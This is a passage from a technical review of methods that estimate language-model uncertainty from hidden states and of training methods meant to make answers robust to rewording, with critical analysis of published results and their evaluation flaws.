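with w again the difference between the two output vectors. A push of length ε along this direction lowers the margin from m to m − ε‖w‖, so the answer flips at ε = m/‖w‖. With more tokens, the push leads towards a mixture of the rivals, weighted by their probabilities, and may miss the nearest one. (The Token Constraint Bound estimates a related tolerance without any pushing.)

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the network on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro after training it on other benchmarks. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, first for CCPS and then for the best of nine rival methods.

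| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.62 |

These figures are averages of separate scores for each subject, so CCPS can't score higher just by distinguishing harder subjects from easier ones. It does best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

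CCPS does even better on calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into ten groups by predicted confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. CCPS had an ECE of 4.2 to 8.7 percent, and its ECE was the lowest in all 12 comparisons. But a method can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 70 percent produces an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

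CCPS clearly predicts correctness, but the pushes may not be the reason. CCPS pushes the hidden state after the last layer, so no further layers process the change, and all 75 numbers can be computed from the original hidden state and the fixed output vectors. A classifier trained directly on the hidden state has the same information. CCPS may still make that information easier to learn from limited examples. Comparing it with direct classifiers could test this.

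The paper includes three such classifiers, which read the middle, upper-middle and final layers, but their AUROCs are between 0.49 and 0.51 in every test. Hidden states are usually far more informative than that. Tan and colleagues' probes, for example, reached 0.79 even on the self-consistent errors of Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice MMLU, the three classifiers were right about Llama-3.1-8B's answers 64.9 percent of the time, and 64.4 percent of those answers were correct, so the classifiers probably labeled nearly every answer correct. They seem to have learned almost nothing, so comparing against them is a poor test of what the pushes add.

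Khanmohammadi and colleagues also examined which features the network relies on. Larger flip distances and larger margins after a push raised its confidence, but so did low entropy before any push. Twelve of the 75 features describe only the undisturbed output, and the paper reports no version of CCPS trained on those 12 alone. The margins before and after a push are closely related, so the network could rely heavily on the margin after a push even if the margin before it would work as well.

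*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trains probes to become steadily less confident as a disturbance to the hidden state grows, whereas the confidence of ordinary probes rises and falls erratically. The paper takes this smooth decline as evidence that the probes capture a stability structure in the model, but it may be a property of the probes alone, since they were trained to produce it.

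### Sampling several answers

Another way to avoid paraphrases is to keep the wording fixed and let the model choose its tokens at random. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled ten answers to each question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the model's middle layer. From these they built a covariance matrix Σ, with one row and one column per answer, and computed their EigenScore:

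E = (1/K)·log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K)·Σᵢ log λᵢ

K is the number of answers, and α is a small constant (0.001) that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much the states vary in one direction. If the states follow a normal distribution, the log-determinant of their covariance gives their entropy, apart from constants.

The spread S² adds up the variation in all directions, but EigenScore averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it depends heavily on how many directions the states vary in. Eigenvalues of 4 and 4 have almost the same sum as eigenvalues of 8 and 0.001, but their logarithms add up to 2.8 for the first pair and −4.8 for the second. Ten answers that all differ therefore tend to score much higher than ten answers split between two alternatives, even if the spread is the same.

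Chen and colleagues tested the score on four sets of questions with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was up to 5.6 points higher on CoQA, and up to 8.9 points higher on SQuAD, than that of word overlap between the sampled answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did better than the score, and it can be computed from a single answer. Chen and colleagues did not compare the score with semantic entropy, which also measures differences in meaning between sampled answers.

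EigenScore uses the state at the end of each answer, so a difference in wording alone changes the state, as it does with Yu and colleagues' distances. The score also misses self-consistent errors, since ten identical wrong answers have very similar states. To counter this, Chen and colleagues clip the most extreme 0.2 percent of values at each end in the second-to-last layer, with the aim of making the model less overconfident. Even with clipping, the method varies only the sampling, so it can't show whether an answer would stay the same if the question were paraphrased.

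Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, applied a similar idea to agents that search for and read documents before answering. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and recorded the last token's hidden state at the fourth step of each run. For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity between these states over all pairs of runs. They then checked whether the agent behaved more consistently on questions with more similar states, as measured by the variation in its number of steps (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

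The correlation at the middle layer was −0.348. More similar states went with steadier runs, but similarity accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in steadiness between questions. The relationship was strong for easy questions (−0.57) and absent for hard ones (−0.02). It was stronger overall in Qwen2.5-72B (−0.65 at its best layer) and reached −0.83 with Llama on a different benchmark.

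Much of the relationship in Llama arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, which makes both their hidden states and their next steps more alike. The similarity of the retrieved text correlated with variation in steps at −0.63, more strongly than the hidden states did. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who can read the retrieved documents could therefore predict this variation better than the hidden states do, without access to the model's internals.

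A prompting experiment supports this explanation. Mehta and Datta took runs with the same first three steps and added an instruction to commit to a strategy, neutral filler of the same length, or nothing.

| Added text | Similarity of hidden states | Variation in steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3 |
| Neutral filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8 |

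The filler made the states more alike but did not make the runs steadier. Shared words can evidently raise raw cosine similarity between runs, as they can between paraphrases. The instruction to commit reduced variation compared with the filler, but its advantage over adding nothing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction also did not improve accuracy.

Similar states did not indicate a correct answer either. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right with 21 on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarity also did not predict whether the runs would agree on an answer (the correlation was −0.13, which could also be due to chance).

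### Comparing layers within one run

Some methods need only one run because they compare a token's hidden states at different layers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, start from the assumption that uncertainty shows up in how much these states vary. For each generated token, their method, SIVR, computes three numbers:

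- the log-determinant of the covariance of the token's states across all layers, which measures how widely they spread
- the circular variance, which measures how much their direction changes
- the entropy of the model's prediction for that token.

To compute the circular variance, Srey and colleagues scale every state to length 1, average the results and subtract the length of that average from 1. If the states at all layers point in the same direction, the circular variance is 0. Two states at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have an average of length 0.71 and so a circular variance of 0.29.

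SIVR then passes the numbers for every token, in order, to a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers. Keeping the order can reveal where an error occurs. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the log-determinant jumps at "Portugal". (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.)

The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over seven sets of questions. The hidden-state probe is the same kind of classifier that failed in the CCPS study. Chain-of-Embedding is an older score based on how far and in what direction the hidden state moves from each layer to the next.

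| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

SIVR is 3 to 6 points better than the probe, but it uses the whole answer, while the probe uses a single vector. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from measuring variation and how much from using every token. Results also differ greatly between tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR reached 0.89 on TriviaQA's factual questions but 0.64 on MMLU. CCPS reached 0.77 on MMLU with the same model, but the two studies are hard to compare because the probability of the answer performed no better than chance (0.50) in the SIVR study.

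Variation between layers may have little to do with stability under paraphrase. Drift compares the same layer across two wordings, while SIVR compares different layers for one wording. A state has to change from layer to layer for the model to work out an answer, and these changes could be large but almost identical for every wording.

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, estimate uncertainty from hidden states across layers without training a classifier. They compute the cosine similarity s between a token's state at each layer and its state at the final layer, then find the layer τ where the curve of s bends most sharply. Half of their score is 1 minus the variance of s before τ, so it is high if the early similarities are steady, and the other half is the average slope of s after τ.

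The slope behaves oddly. The final layer's similarity to itself is always 1, so the average slope over the remaining layers is

(1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

where L is the last layer. Take a model with 32 layers. A token whose similarity is already 0.9 at layer 12 gets 0.1/20, or 0.005. One that is still at 0.3 at layer 28 gets 0.7/4, or 0.175. The formula treats the second token as the more confident one, although Bu and colleagues designed the score around their observation that confident predictions settle early.

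The score still works fairly well. On four sets of questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78, which was 0.6 to 3.3 points above the best of six other methods. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. On some sets, it cut the running time from about 25 hours to one. The other methods often sampled five answers per question, which would explain a fivefold saving, and the rest came from other processing in their scripts.

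### Predicting consistency from a single pass

Unlike the methods above, which estimate other quantities, *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) predicts consistency across wordings directly. Across several tests, it finds that the hidden states and output scores from a single pass contain signals that predict how consistently a model would answer equivalent versions of a question about a picture. The paper suggests that consistent examples lie in familiar, coherent regions of the model's internal space, while unstable ones deviate from those regions in detectable ways.

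Such a predictor needs no answer key, but training it still requires paraphrases, because it learns which examples are consistent from questions that the model has already answered in several versions. Once trained, it can assess new questions without any rewording, so developers only have to paraphrase the training questions.

Even an accurate prediction of this kind would not measure internal stability. One hidden state has no spread, so the predictor must rely on the state's position and the output scores. Those scores include the margin, so this predictor, like any internal index, has to outperform the margin alone. Hidden-state probes do not always predict correctness better than the model's output confidence does. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, they did so in only seven of 12 comparisons.

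### Cost, access and labels

The methods have considerably different requirements, but all of them need access to a model's internals, so an outside user of a closed model can't apply them.

| Method | What varies | Extra work for each question | Labels for training | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Final hidden state | One gradient and five output steps per answer token | Right and wrong answers | Correctness |
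| EigenScore | Sampled answer | Ten sampled answers | None | Correctness |
| Similarity between agent runs | Run | Several partial runs | None | Steadiness of behaviour |
| SIVR | Layer | Small classifier | Right and wrong answers | Correctness |
| Bu and colleagues' score | Layer | Almost none | None | Correctness |
| Single-pass prediction | Nothing | Small classifier | Consistent and inconsistent examples | Consistency across equivalent inputs |

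Only single-pass prediction has been tested against real rewordings, and only on models that answer questions about pictures. The studies of CCPS, EigenScore, SIVR and Bu and colleagues' score measured how well each score predicts whether the answer to one wording is right. A high AUROC in these studies is evidence that the score detects errors, but not that it can replace an index computed from paraphrases.

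### Does the signal come from stability?

A classifier that uses measures of stability may perform well because those measures also reflect difficulty or confidence, so good performance doesn't prove that stability matters. A better test compares two classifiers that differ only in whether they receive the stability measures.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares a classifier that uses ordinary hidden states with one that also uses how those states change when a keyword perturbs them. On questions about scientists, the extra information raised the AUROC by 1.6 points for Llama, 1.8 for Mistral and 9.1 for Qwen. It helped most on questions from other fields, where ordinary hidden states lost much of their predictive power. The changes therefore add useful information, but the classifier receives them as whole vectors, so it could be learning from their direction, which an index based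 on distance discards.

In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026), a confidence estimator takes hidden states, summary statistics and stability measures as input. Removing the stability measures lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.74 and raised its ECE from 5 to 15 percent, while removing the summary statistics lowered the AUROC only to 0.79. This is further evidence that stability measures can give a classifier information it does not get from hidden states alone, at least on this benchmark.

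Mehta and Datta trained a classifier to tell the steadier half of the questions from the less steady half, with mixed results. With Llama, the similarity of the middle-layer states gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, while a summary of the states based on their main directions of variation reached 0.85. With Qwen, similarity did better, at 0.86 compared with 0.67 for the summary.

CCPS is also limited as a substitute for paraphrasing because it measures how far the state can move straight towards rival answers before the answer flips, but not how far a paraphrase would move it in that direction. Two questions with the same flip distance could therefore differ greatly in how stable their answers are under rewording, if paraphrases move one state towards a rival answer and the other sideways.

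## Does training for stable representations make models more robust?

Stable hidden states and correct answers may be correlated only because both depend on how easy or familiar a question is. Training can test whether stability itself makes answers robust. If it does, a model trained to keep its hidden states close together when a question is reworded should change its answers less often, without losing accuracy. If ease or familiarity explains the correlation, the states will move closer together but the answers will change as often as before.

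A model trained for stable representations on several wordings of each question also sees more varied text, which may itself improve robustness. A fair test compares it with a second model that gets the same data and the same amount of training, but without the objective of keeping representations stable.

### A penalty on spread

The simplest way to apply that pressure is to add the spread of the hidden states to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

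L = L_answer + λ·S²

L_answer is the usual loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. S² is the squared spread across wordings, averaged over questions, and λ sets its weight.

A model can reduce this penalty without becoming more stable in any useful sense. In the earlier example, the three states for Ana's notebook problem had an S² of 2.67. Halving every hidden state cuts that to 0.67. If these are final-layer states, the answers stay the same in most models, because those models rescale the state before computing token scores. The penalty is zero if a model maps every question to the same point, as in the collapse described earlier. L_answer discourages a complete collapse, but the model can still merge questions that its training data never require it to tell apart.

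A contrastive loss guards against this by comparing each state h with a state h⁺ for another wording of the same question and with states h⁻ for other questions:

L_contrast = −log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / (e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. With two other questions, a collapsed model has a cosine of 1 for every pair and a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. If the two wordings have a cosine of 0.9, the other questions have cosines of 0.6 and τ is 0.05, the loss is only 0.005. But a model can also reach a loss this low by pushing different questions apart without bringing the wordings of each one closer together.

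### Training models to give the same answer

Most training methods for robustness target the model's answers and change its hidden states only indirectly. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) used 11 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, each with 4 to 15 prompt templates that word the task differently. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama family.

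Their method, F²C, takes its training answers from the model itself. Suppose a model answers "yes" under four of five prompt templates and "no" under the fifth. F²C treats "yes" as correct because more than half of the answers agree. If no answer has a majority, it skips the question. The first loss, consensus cross-entropy (CCE), raises the probability of "yes" under all five templates. F²C then selects the templates where "yes" has the clearest lead in probability, say three of them. A second loss moves the answer probabilities under the other two templates towards the average of those three, and a third loss moves the selected three closer to one another.

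The paper calls the second and third losses "representation alignment", but they compare output probabilities. None of the three losses contains a hidden state.

The table shows how training changed Qwen's results, in percentage points averaged over the 11 datasets. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. F1 measures correctness, counting both false alarms and misses. Swarm distillation is an older method that pulls the probabilities under every template towards their overall average, regardless of the majority answer.

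| Training method | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| CCE alone | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| F²C | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

CCE, which trains the model on the majority answer, accounts by itself for all of F²C's gain in agreement and nearly all of its gain in F1. The alignment losses add little. With Llama, F²C raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

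These gains depend on the majority answer being right. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the majority answers had an F1 of only 1.2 out of 100 before training. F²C raised agreement from 85.0 to 87.0 percent but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

The improvement often carries over to new material. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs. It also generally rose on templates they had left out of training. However, they chose each answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found exaggerates prompt sensitivity. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting quirks of the scoring.

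### Cause or by-product?

Hejabi and colleagues also compared the final-layer hidden states just before the answer, averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of templates for each question. After training with F²C, this similarity was higher on 10 of the 11 datasets, and the average change over all 11 was +0.040.

They then checked for collapse on four datasets in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. They averaged each question's states over its templates and grouped the questions by correct answer. On one of them, RTE, the cosine distance between the centres of the groups rose from 0.028 to 0.032, while the average distance from a question to its own group's centre fell from 0.022 to 0.018. On the other three, the groups also stayed at least as far apart as before. This rules out a collapse onto one point. A larger common component is also an unlikely explanation,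 because it would have reduced both distances.

But the second distance is between different questions with the same answer, and their representations moved closer together. That reduces part of the between-item distance, so a stability index that divides by it could rise less than expected from the raw cosines, or fall.

The higher similarity is also an expected by-product of training a model to give the same answer under every template. The final layer's state determines the first token of the answer, so this training will tend to make these states more alike, whether or not earlier layers have changed. Similarity fell only on CB, by 0.021, yet agreement there rose from 46.7 to 50.3 percent. This suggests that agreement can improve without more similar states, but the evidence is weak because CB has only 56 test questions.

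To show that the internal change causes the robustness, an experiment has to act on the hidden states themselves.

### A gain that disappeared

Labiosa and colleagues tried this with the adapters they trained on corrupted mathematical problems. To the usual loss they added

L_stab = 1 − cos(average state with the adapter, average state without it)

The second state comes from the original, frozen model. This fixed target prevents collapse, but its effect depends on which text the frozen model is given, which the paper does not specify. If it is given the clean problem, the penalty pulls the states for corrupted text towards those for clean text. If it is given the same corrupted problem, the penalty starts at zero and discourages any repair that changes the states.

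An adapter on layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 raised accuracy on corrupted problems by 7.3 percentage points in Labiosa and colleagues' first evaluation. When they scored the same trained adapter again with more room for the model's written reasoning, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

The first evaluation stopped every solution after 100 tokens. A scoring program read the final number from a marked line at the end, and marked the answer wrong if the model had not reached that line. This favours any training that makes solutions shorter. Suppose the original model can solve 80 of 100 problems but finishes only 50 of those solutions within the limit, while an adapted model that writes more briefly can solve 75 and finishes 60. The adapted model would score 10 points higher under the limit, even though it can solve 5 fewer problems.

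The stability penalty did not cause the apparent gain, because an adapter trained without it showed the same pattern. On layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, that adapter gained 11.6 points when answers were limited to 100 tokens but lost 7.5 when the limit was 512. Labiosa and colleagues recommend comparing any such method with a control matched for answer length. A model trained to write equally short solutions without the penalty would show the same false gain. Scoring existing models again with a generous limit takes less work and reveals the problem just as well.

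They also compared training with and without the stability penalty, keeping the longer limit and everything else the same. The penalty lowered Phi-3.5's accuracy on corrupted problems by 1.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the training run. It is unclear whether the penalty worked as intended, because the paper does not report whether the states for clean and corrupted text moved closer together. The result for corrupted text may also not apply to paraphrases.

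Their earlier experiments show another way results can mislead. At λ = 0.3, the stability penalty made up at most 0.6 percent of the total loss, so the training barely targeted stability. They still compared two versions of the penalty, one based on cosines and one on squared distances, and each seemed to suit different kinds of corruption. The pattern disappeared once every kind of corruption affected the same share of the text.

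### Taking account of stability when editing facts

Shi and colleagues applied their indices to knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model without retraining it. For example, an edit might change the model's answer about a person's native language from Dutch to French. A good edit also works when the question is reworded, and it leaves other facts unchanged.

Shi and colleagues' method, LatentDPO, starts with the output of an existing editing method and can add a correction vector to the final token's hidden state. For each new fact, they fit the vector on 100 prompts to make the new answer more probable. They apply it only to prompts whose embeddings are close to those of the fitting prompts.

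A small classifier then chooses between the edit alone and the edit with the correction. It learns from preferences built partly on simplified versions of LSS and KTS. Rearranging the paper's two formulas gives the advantage of the correction as

0.7·(A₁ − A₀) + 0.3·(q_LSS + q_KTS − 1)

A₁ is 1 if the edit succeeds on the standard prompt with the correction and 0 if it fails, and A₀ is the same without the correction. The two q values rank the fact's stability from 0 to 1. The stability term is at most 0.3 in size, so it only breaks ties in success, favouring the correction when stability is high. Stability can also influence the decision through the classifier's inputs, since 8 of the 14 features come from the simplified indices.

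The table shows success rates in percent over 1,998 edits, without and with LatentDPO. The last column, specificity, measures how well the model keeps its answers about related facts that should not change.

| Editing method and model | Standard prompt | Reworded prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.4 → 99.7 | 73.7 → 80.5 | 80.6 → 80.3 |
| ROME, LLaMA 2-7B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 67.4 → 75.8 | 93.9 → 93.3 |
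| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 72.4 → 87.1 | 38.9 → 55.0 | 87.6 → 86.9 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA 2-7B | 76.1 → 90.8 | 54.2 → 69.2 | 74.4 → 73.5 |
| SAKE, GPT2-XL | 94.6 → 96.8 | 84.0 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 83.1 |
| SAKE, LLaMA 2-7B | 96.7 → 97.7 | 80.7 → 88.4 | 84.7 → 83.7 |

Success on reworded prompts rises by 6.8 to 16.1 points, and specificity falls by 0.3 to 1.1 points. This is a clear improvement as an editing method. The classifier made all of its decisions on kinds of fact it had not trained on.

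The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of stability. The correction pushes the hidden state towards the new answer on 100 different prompts, so it should help with reworded questions even if the classifier doesn't use stability at all. The published comparison is with each editing method alone. Applying the correction to every fact, or training the classifier without the stability terms, would show how much stability contributes. LatentDPO also doesn't train the language model to have more stable states, which Shi and colleagues leave to future work.

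### Variation between templates and variation between questions

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), is the broadest comparison of training methods. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on the 11 datasets that Hejabi's group used, so both the tasks and the templates in the test were new to the models.

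The thesis separates two kinds of variation in the model's scores. Global variation is how much the average score over all questions differs between templates. Local variance is how much the score for a single question varies across templates, averaged over questions. If each score is either right or wrong, local variance is the average of θ(1 − θ), where θ is again the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right.

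A model's overall accuracy can stay the same across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Suppose that a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one template, and only the second with another. Both templates score 50 percent, but whether each answer is correct depends entirely on the template. To measure this, Sadrieh averages the gap between the best and worst template for each question, then calculates the share of it that a fixed ranking of templates cannot explain. In the example, this share is 100 percent. Across the four models and 11 datasets, it averages 54 percent, so comparing only the overall best and worst templates would miss about half of the per-question gap. This would be expected if different templates change the outcome on different questions where the model's leading answers are nearly tied.

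The main measure in the thesis, conditional local variance, leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under every template, because consistent failure would otherwise count as stability. But the average can still improve if training makes the model always fail a question it used to answer correctly some of the time, because that question is then left out.

### Merging the gradients

When a model trains on several templates at once, each template produces its own gradient, and standard training averages them. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sadrieh found that the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57 percent of the weights, and that averaging reduced the gradients' length by about a fifth. Five unrelated gradients would conflict on about 94 percent of the weights, so the templates agreed more than they would by chance. The conflict was greatest in the first layers.

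The thesis introduces two ways to reduce this conflict. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest fifth of the entries in each template's gradient to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative values separately and averages only those on the side with the larger total. If three templates would change a weight by 3, 2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, but Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and uses 2.5. Prompt-DARE does the same, except that it drops a fifth of the entries at random and scales up the rest.

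In the two small models, these methods roughly halved conditional local variance compared with the other methods. They lowered accuracy somewhat in Llama-3.2-1B but were the most accurate methods in Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small adapters. Mixing all templates in random order gave the best accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably reduce local variance.

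PPCL, an older method that penalises differences between the output probabilities under different templates, had erratic results. It was the best method on every measure in Llama-3.1-8B, but in both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. In the Llama models, it made outputs more alike on the training tasks but not on new ones.

### Moving the hidden states themselves

CoIN, another older method in the comparison, adds the contrastive loss described above to ordinary training. This loss is normally computed from the hidden state at the last token of the answer. By then the text already contains the answer, and CoIN uses contrasting questions with different answers. The model can therefore reduce the loss by representing the answer, without representing the reworded question any more consistently.

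The measurements fit this explanation. Sadrieh compared the similarity between states for two templates of the same question with the similarity between states for different questions. CoIN increased the difference more than any other method at the end of the answer, but it did not do so consistently at the end of the prompt, before the model has chosen an answer.

Sadrieh then moved the loss to the last token of the prompt and changed nothing else. In the two small models, the separation at that token rose to 0.61, from 0.21 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.08 in Qwen3-0.6B, and was higher than with any other method. Local variance stayed the same or got slightly worse, though it should have fallen if internal stability made answers robust. The answer score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen.

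In these two models, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE had the lowest local variance, with much less separation between the hidden states. So the training that changed the hidden states most did not make the answers more robust, while these two methods did so with a smaller change.

The stability hypothesis could still be true despite this result. Separation is the difference between two similarities, so it can rise because different questions move apart, even if the wordings of each question stay as scattered as before. Reporting the two similarities separately would show whether that happened here. CoIN may also have brought the states together in directions that don't affect the answer, since most drift doesn't seem to affect it. Sadrieh also kept the loss weight and τ recommended for the original version, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

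### What each experiment changed

| Experiment | What training acted on | Perturbation | Change in hidden states | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F²C | Output probabilities | Prompt templates | More alike on 10 of 11 datasets | Agreement up 11.6 points (Qwen) |
| Stability penalty of Labiosa and colleagues | Output probabilities and hidden states | Corrupted text | Not reported | Accuracy down 1.2 to 3.9 points |
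| LatentDPO | Choice between two edits | Reworded prompts | Not reported | Success up 6.8 to 16.1 points |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Gradients of the ordinary loss | Prompt templates | Separation remains small | Local variance roughly halved in small models |
| CoIN, end of prompt | Output probabilities and hidden states | Prompt templates | Separation up to 0.61 | Local variance no better |

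Only two of these designs change how training treats hidden states and keep the rest of the training fixed. One switches the stability penalty on and off, and the other moves CoIN's loss from the answer to the prompt. Neither change improved robustness. The second design is the stronger test because it confirms that the hidden states changed, although it covers only two models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer.

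The successful methods all change something besides internal stability, so their gains can't be attributed to stability alone. F²C trains the answers directly, LatentDPO adds a correction that could work without the stability terms, and gradient merging changes the updates to every weight. A decisive experiment would train two models on the same paraphrases, but penalize only one for spread among its representations of the same item. It would need to confirm that the penalty reduced this spread without reducing the distance between different items, and then compare how often each model's answers change across paraphrases that neither had seen.
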